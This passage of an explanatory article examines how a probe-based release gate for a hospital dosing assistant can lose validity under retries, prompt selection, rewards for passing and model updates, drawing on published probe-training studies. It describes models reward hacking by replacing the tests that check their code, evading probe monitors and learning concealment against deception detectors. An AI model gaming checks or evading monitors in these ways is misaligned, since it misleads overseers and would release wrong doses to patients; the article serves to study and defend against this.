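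Next they set the thresholds and train the classifiers on 30 of the 40 drugs, then test on the other ten. The AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.66 for the concept features and from 0.79 to 0.70 for the three simple predictors. Splitting by patient alone did not reveal this drop because every drug in the test had also appeared in training. The lower figures are the relevant ones if the hospital wants to add a new drug to its list.

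The last problem is that a single correct dose may be luck. Suppose three patients have clearances of 50, 35 and 15 ml a minute, and their correct doses of a drug are 75, 50 and 25 mg. An assistant that writes 50 mg whenever the clearance feature is active is right for the second patient and wrong for the other two, although the feature is active for all three. A test with only the second patient would find an active feature and a correct dose, and would miss the errors.

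The engineers write 200 families of ten cases. Within each family, they vary the clearance, the other medicines, the order of the notes and the doctor's wording, and a pharmacist sets the right dose for each variant. Assistant B is still right in 80% of the cases, but it gets all ten right in only 90 of the 200 families. This standard is still lenient, since an assistant with an 80% chance of being right on each variant would get all ten right about 11% of the time by luck.

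The gate opens for all ten variants in 77 of the 90 families where the assistant answers every variant correctly, and in 87 of the 110 families where the assistant makes at least one mistake. If a doctor knows that the gate opened for all ten variants in a family, the chance that the assistant got them all right is 47%, compared with 45% without that information.

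## Keeping the gate valid when the model is trained or selected by it

All of these tests cover one version of the assistant, before anyone had a reason to raise its readings. Once the gate is running, people have a reason, because doctors dislike blocked answers and the pass rate is easy to report. The hospital might train the assistant with a reward for passing. Even without training, it might let the assistant retry after a block, or choose prompts or model versions by their pass rates. Even if nobody pays attention to the pass rate, ordinary updates change the assistant's activations while the gate's directions and thresholds stay fixed.

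### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants, all of which can affect a gate:

- Regressional: a measure is partly noise, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest ones. If the assistant drafts eight doses and the hospital releases the one with the highest clearance reading, part of that reading is chance. The dose will be right less often than the same reading would suggest for a single draft.
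- Extremal: the link between the measure and the goal may not hold at extreme values. If the readings in the engineers' marked cases never went above 8 and training pushes them to 20, the marked cases are no guide to whether those answers are right.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Careful answers often discuss the patient's clearance. Making the assistant recite a paragraph about clearance before every dose may raise the reading without changing the dose.
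- Adversarial: somebody with a different goal takes advantage of the measure. A supplier who is paid for every released answer earns more from an assistant that passes often than from one that is right often.

The regressional variant is the easiest to handle, because a new set of marked cases will show the true accuracy. The causal variant is probably the main danger for the hospital's gate, because its original features responded more strongly to jargon than to the patient's condition.

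### Retries, prompts and checkpoints

Retries weakened the hospital's original gate, and they can ruin even a good one. Suppose the hospital had a gate that passed 95% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones (all the hospital's figures are again invented). With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, 97.4% of the released answers would be right. Now the hospital lets the assistant try up to ten times. If it writes the same wrong dose each time and its readings vary independently, the chance that the dose passes at least once is

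1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Nearly all the right answers pass too, so the accuracy of released answers falls to 86%, about the same as with the hospital's original gate and a single attempt.

Real retries are not independent, because the patient's file stays the same. If the readings depended only on the file, ten attempts would pass no more wrong answers than one attempt would. The true rate lies between 10% and 65%, and the engineers can measure it by drafting ten answers for each marked case. They should also count the doctors' own retries. A doctor who rewords a blocked question three times has made four attempts, even if the software records four questions.

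Choosing a prompt by its pass rate works much like a retry, though less obviously. Suppose engineers test 20 system prompts on 200 questions each, and every prompt has a true pass rate of 88%. The best one will typically show about 92% by luck. This does little harm, since the winning prompt is no worse than the others. The problem is more serious if one prompt tells the assistant to think about kidney clearance. Kowalski and colleagues found with simpler concepts that naming a concept can raise its reading without improving the model's answers, so that prompt could win without making any dose more accurate. The same can happen when engineers compare checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Even if training never used the readings, the checkpoint that passes most often may be the one whose wrong answers pass most often.

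### What a reward for passing can do

Training is a stronger pressure because it changes the assistant itself. Suppose the hospital rewards the assistant for passing its original gate, and the assistant learns to produce high readings for nearly every answer without getting any better at dosing:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers released | 7,600 of 8,000 | 7,600 of 8,000 |
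| Wrong answers released | 1,200 of 2,000 | 1,900 of 2,000 |
| Share released | 88% | 95% |
| Released accuracy | 86.4% | 80.0% |

The gate now passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so a pass is no evidence that an answer is right. But the hospital's report shows the pass rate rising from 88% to 95%. The hospital can't tell from the pass rate alone that the gate has stopped working, because the rate would also have risen to 95% if the assistant had learned to get every dose right and the gate had still passed 95% of right answers.

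The reward can be implicit. If the engineers train the assistant on the released answers, 13.6% of its training examples are wrong, and all of the wrong ones have high readings, so the assistant would learn from the kind of mistake that the gate lets through.

### Goodfire's feature rewards

Training on a reading is useful because checking answers is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a cheap substitute for fact-checking in *Features as Rewards*. They estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro to check facts with web search over 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

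Their system runs while Gemma-3-12B-IT writes long factual answers. One probe locates the claims, and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the system prompts the model to keep, correct or retract it. Two further probes then estimate whether the correction or retraction succeeded, and their scores become the reward. Gemini labelled the training examples for all four probes.

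The reward probes run on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model being trained. The model being trained can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by representing the same text differently. The frozen copy is also used to check whether each correction is readable and specific. A correction that fails this check gets zero or negative reward, regardless of the probe's score.

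With the whole system running, and with the best of 32 attempts chosen for each correction, the trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in an answer improve the text that follows | 35 |
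| Corrections and retractions resolve individual claims | 13 |

So only 10 of the 58 points come from the model making fewer false claims without help. The inserted corrections also helped the untrained model, reducing its false claims by 24.9%, according to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

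To check whether the reward probes still worked, the team used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained model. The success rates were essentially the same. In a separate test on the original model, the share of successful corrections kept rising as the team increased the number of candidates to 256, and it ended nearly 15 percentage points higher than when the model rated its own corrections. Selecting by a probe's reading can therefore improve answers if the probe is good enough, although Gemini, whose labels had trained the probes, again judged which corrections succeeded.

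This is encouraging, and it is the closest published case to a release gate because training rewarded the model for raising a desired probe reading. But the check covers only one training run, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point". The check also tests only how the probes rank corrections. If training had raised every reading by the same amount, the ranking would be unchanged, but a gate with a fixed threshold would open more often.

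### Probes that survived training on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to respond less offensively to offensive online comments. For each comment, the original model wrote five responses. A toxicity probe picked the least and most toxic, and the training taught the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they replaced the probe with a classifier that reads only the text and repeated the process.

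Afterwards they tested held-out probes, which they had trained earlier but not used to train the model, and new probes fitted to the finished model. Before training, 23% of the responses were toxic.

| Who picked the responses | Toxic responses after training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
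| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, the probes worked best on the models that probes had helped to train. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on preferences based on a probe's scores helps preserve the features the probe reads. That may be right, but they ran each setup once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the difference between 11% and 14% toxicity is three responses.

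Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a score. In their second method, that calculation ran back through the probe, so training could lower the probe's score by changing the activations directly. Ordinary training on toxic comments raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%, and adding the probe's score as a penalty held it to 35%. The single probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for the same kind of probe after ordinary training. New probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe that the scores had mostly shifted downwards without changing order, in which case a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

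Later work at Goodfire supports the distinction between the two methods. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to avoid unwanted concepts. In their reward-hacking experiments, the original probe became much worse when training backpropagated through its score, even where the unwanted behaviour had stopped. In the runs they evaluated without this backpropagation, the probe stayed largely reliable. Newly fitted linear probes recovered the concept in most settings. They also describe cases in which a concept moves to a new direction, disappears from the layer, or remains in a form that a linear probe can't read; a new linear probe helps only in the first case.

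### Monitors against reward hacking

A less reassuring study appeared in November. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. In their main task, the model solved programming problems but could replace the tests that checked its solution. It learned to do so in all ten unmonitored runs. Wong et al. then added a monitor, either a probe or a large language model acting as a judge, and penalised the responses it flagged.

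They first tried simple probes that average the activations over a response or read only the last token. These were very sensitive to length and stopped working well as responses grew longer during training. Probes that score each token separately didn't combine well over long responses. So they adopted an attention probe from Kramár and colleagues, which learns how much weight to give each token and produces one score for the whole response. If the hospital's gate averaged its readings over the assistant's explanation, training could change the result just by making the explanation longer.

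With either monitor, the model still learned to hack in most runs. In the runs with a probe, it began with hacks that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. After hacking had become common, the activations themselves shifted. Wong and colleagues measured this by running the same response through the original and trained models and comparing the probe scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's scores averaged 0.24 lower. The shift was concentrated at the monitored layer and one nearby layer.

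A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random. These matched or outperformed real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. The rewards and the success rate of honest attempts explain the 90% monitor's result. Code receives 0.5 for running and another 3 for passing the tests, and loses 3 if flagged. Around the time hacking became common, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time.

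expected reward for hacking = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

expected reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns more reward as long as the model can't predict which hacks will escape detection. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, and a model that finds it can get the full reward of 3.5. The hospital gate's mistakes also follow a pattern if its false passes are tied to stock phrases.

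The team also compared penalties with screening, which removes flagged responses from the training data. Screening with the probe eliminated the shift in activations, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Stronger penalties reduced hacking but tended to produce larger shifts. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs at the heaviest setting collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty.

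Better training examples didn't fully solve this. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on responses from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to hack. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a monitor, the model didn't learn to hack and its activations didn't shift. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by 0.32, at least as much as the original probe's. Good behaviour during training therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor is still accurate.

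In another task the model answered patients' questions, and it earned half the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A basic probe penalty had no effect. After the team lowered the threshold, used easier questions and screened out the flagged answers, the rate of wrong agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points. The probe was poor at recognising such answers, with an AUROC of 0.65, and it flagged 48% of the acceptable ones. Those error rates are tolerable for filtering training data, where losing good examples does little harm, but they would make a release gate useless.

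The study covers one small model and known loopholes, so larger models may behave differently. More generally, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (ICML, 2026) found that training against a deception detector can lead to either honesty or concealment.

### Pushing a wanted reading up

Most of these experiments train the model to lower an unwanted reading, whereas rewarding a model for passing a release gate trains it to raise a wanted one. Prasad and colleagues rewarded wanted readings but took them from a frozen copy of the model. Wehner and Fritz's preference method also used readings from the original model. Wong and colleagues read the activations of the model in training, as a gate would, but penalised high scores. No published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for raising a release gate's readings of its own activations and then measured how many released answers are right.

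Raising a feature's reading may be easier than keeping it low, since a model may only need to add something that activates the feature. To keep the reading low, it has to avoid everything that does, which may be hard if the task involves the concept. Reading the features only at the dose makes the reading harder to raise, but training can also change the activations there.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. In the hospital, the equivalent failure would be a clearance reading that rises while the doses stay wrong. The engineers could test for this by training two copies of the assistant on the pharmacists' marks and giving one an extra reward for passing the gate. If that copy's wrong answers pass much more often than the other's, the reward has damaged the gate.

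### Updates that never use the readings

Readings can become unreliable even when the model isn't rewarded for them. In Wehner and Fritz's table, for example, the new probes did worst on the model trained with the text classifier. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that activations drifted during reinforcement learning with or without a detector penalty. The hospital therefore can't assume that every change in its readings comes from a reward for passing.

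In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps. A simple rotation of the activations accounted for only about half of the drift. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) also found that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) made fixed probes less accurate. New probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models usually still represented the concept, but along a different direction. Training aimed at privacy did the most harm to probes for private information. If this holds more widely, training the assistant on dosing questions could disturb the dosing features more than any others.

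Other updates do less harm. Tsatsos reviews evidence that fine-tuning often reuses what the original model had already learned, and that probes trained on a base model often still work on its chat version. The evidence for SAE features is more mixed. In one comparison that Tsatsos cites, features from base models remained relevant in the chat versions but activated in different patterns.

A gate also needs its threshold to stay correct, which is a stricter requirement. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes for harmful requests to flag 1% of harmless ones, then updated the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the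 worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a team that checked only the AUROC would have missed these changes.

Suppose an update adds 1.0 to every reading in the hospital's original table. The answers keep the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a threshold of 3.0 now releases the answers that a threshold of 2.0 would have released before. The gate releases 1,700 wrong answers instead of 1,200, and the accuracy of released answers falls from 86.4% to 82.3%.

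Shire and Kim repaired their probes without new labels by running stored harmless requests through the updated model and setting a new threshold that again flagged 1% of them. This returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons from the first part of their study. The hospital could similarly use stored right answers to restore the 95% pass rate, but it still wouldn't know how many wrong answers pass, which matters more. An updated assistant may also make new kinds of mistake, so pharmacists have to mark some of its new answers.

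### The dispute over training on internals

In 2026, a public dispute arose over whether anyone should train on a model's internals at all. As Wehner and Fritz mention, opponents call it "the most forbidden technique", after an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz. Critics of Goodfire's plans fear that a model trained on internal readings will learn to produce the right readings while behaving badly in ways the tools no longer detect. They think developers should keep those tools separate from training and use them as a test, in case a future model behaves well only because it knows people are watching. A developer who has trained on the readings can't use them as independent evidence. Some critics also suspect that a reward based on one probe could make a model harder to read with many other probes as well.

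In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, agrees that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool it. But he argues that developers can avoid this by not working against what training is trying to teach, for example by having the probe read a frozen copy of the model. He also proposes using different tools for training and testing, so that the test stays independent. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while the testing tools can be slow and thorough because they run only once, before release. McGrath concedes that this is still hypothetical, and that tools which rely on the same assumptions about how models store information may fail together.

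Neel Nanda, a co-author of the reward-hacking study, defends the research but does not recommend that companies use it on their most advanced models yet. All training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. Experiments can settle whether training on internals does more harm. Nanda is more worried about methods that keep refitting the probe during training, since these might produce a model that no probe can read. Nanda also doubts that today's internal readings are reliable enough to serve as the final test the critics want to protect.

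Training on readings didn't ruin the probes in Prasad and colleagues' work or in Wehner and Fritz's preference training, so a complete ban on such research would be hard to justify. But Wong and colleagues' probes drifted under an ordinary reward penalty, even in runs where the model behaved well. McGrath's plan to hold back a second set of tools is sensible, but another of Wong and colleagues' results suggests it may not be enough. Training that made one judge 43% less accurate also made three judges that had played no part in training 30% to 34% less accurate.

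The hospital has less need to risk training on the readings than a company worried about deception, because pharmacists can check a dose directly, whereas nobody can easily check whether a model is sincere. The hospital can therefore train its assistant on right and wrong doses and leave the readings out of training.

### Safeguards for the dosing gate

The engineers keep the gate's readings out of every decision that shapes the assistant. They don't reward the assistant for passing or use passes to pick training examples, and they choose prompts and checkpoints by how accurate the doses are. The assistant gets one attempt per question unless new information arrives. If the hospital wants to use a reading as a training signal, the engineers should take it from a frozen copy of the assistant, use different features from the gate's, and check that the two sets of features don't fail on the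 same answers.

After every update, including a change of prompt, the engineers run a fixed set of old answers through the previous and the new assistant and compare the readings at the dose. Since the text is identical, any difference comes from the assistant and not from its choice of words. They also repeat the two-by-two test of wording and the tests that remove or swap the clearance feature. Then the new assistant answers a fresh set of questions, pharmacists mark the doses, and the engineers calculate separate pass rates for right and wrong answers before resetting the threshold. If they have to refit the features, they treat the result as a new gate and start from the beginning.

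Between updates, pharmacists mark a random sample of released and blocked answers without seeing the readings. The sample has to be large enough to reveal a fall in accuracy. With 400 released answers, the margin of error around an accuracy of 86.4% is about 3.4 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would normally show. With 100, the margin is 6.7 points, and the hospital could easily miss the same fall. The engineers report the accuracy of the released answers next to the pass rate, so that a higher pass rate alone doesn't count as progress. If the released answers are no longer right more often than the blocked ones, the engineers switch the gate off and send its questions to a pharmacist.
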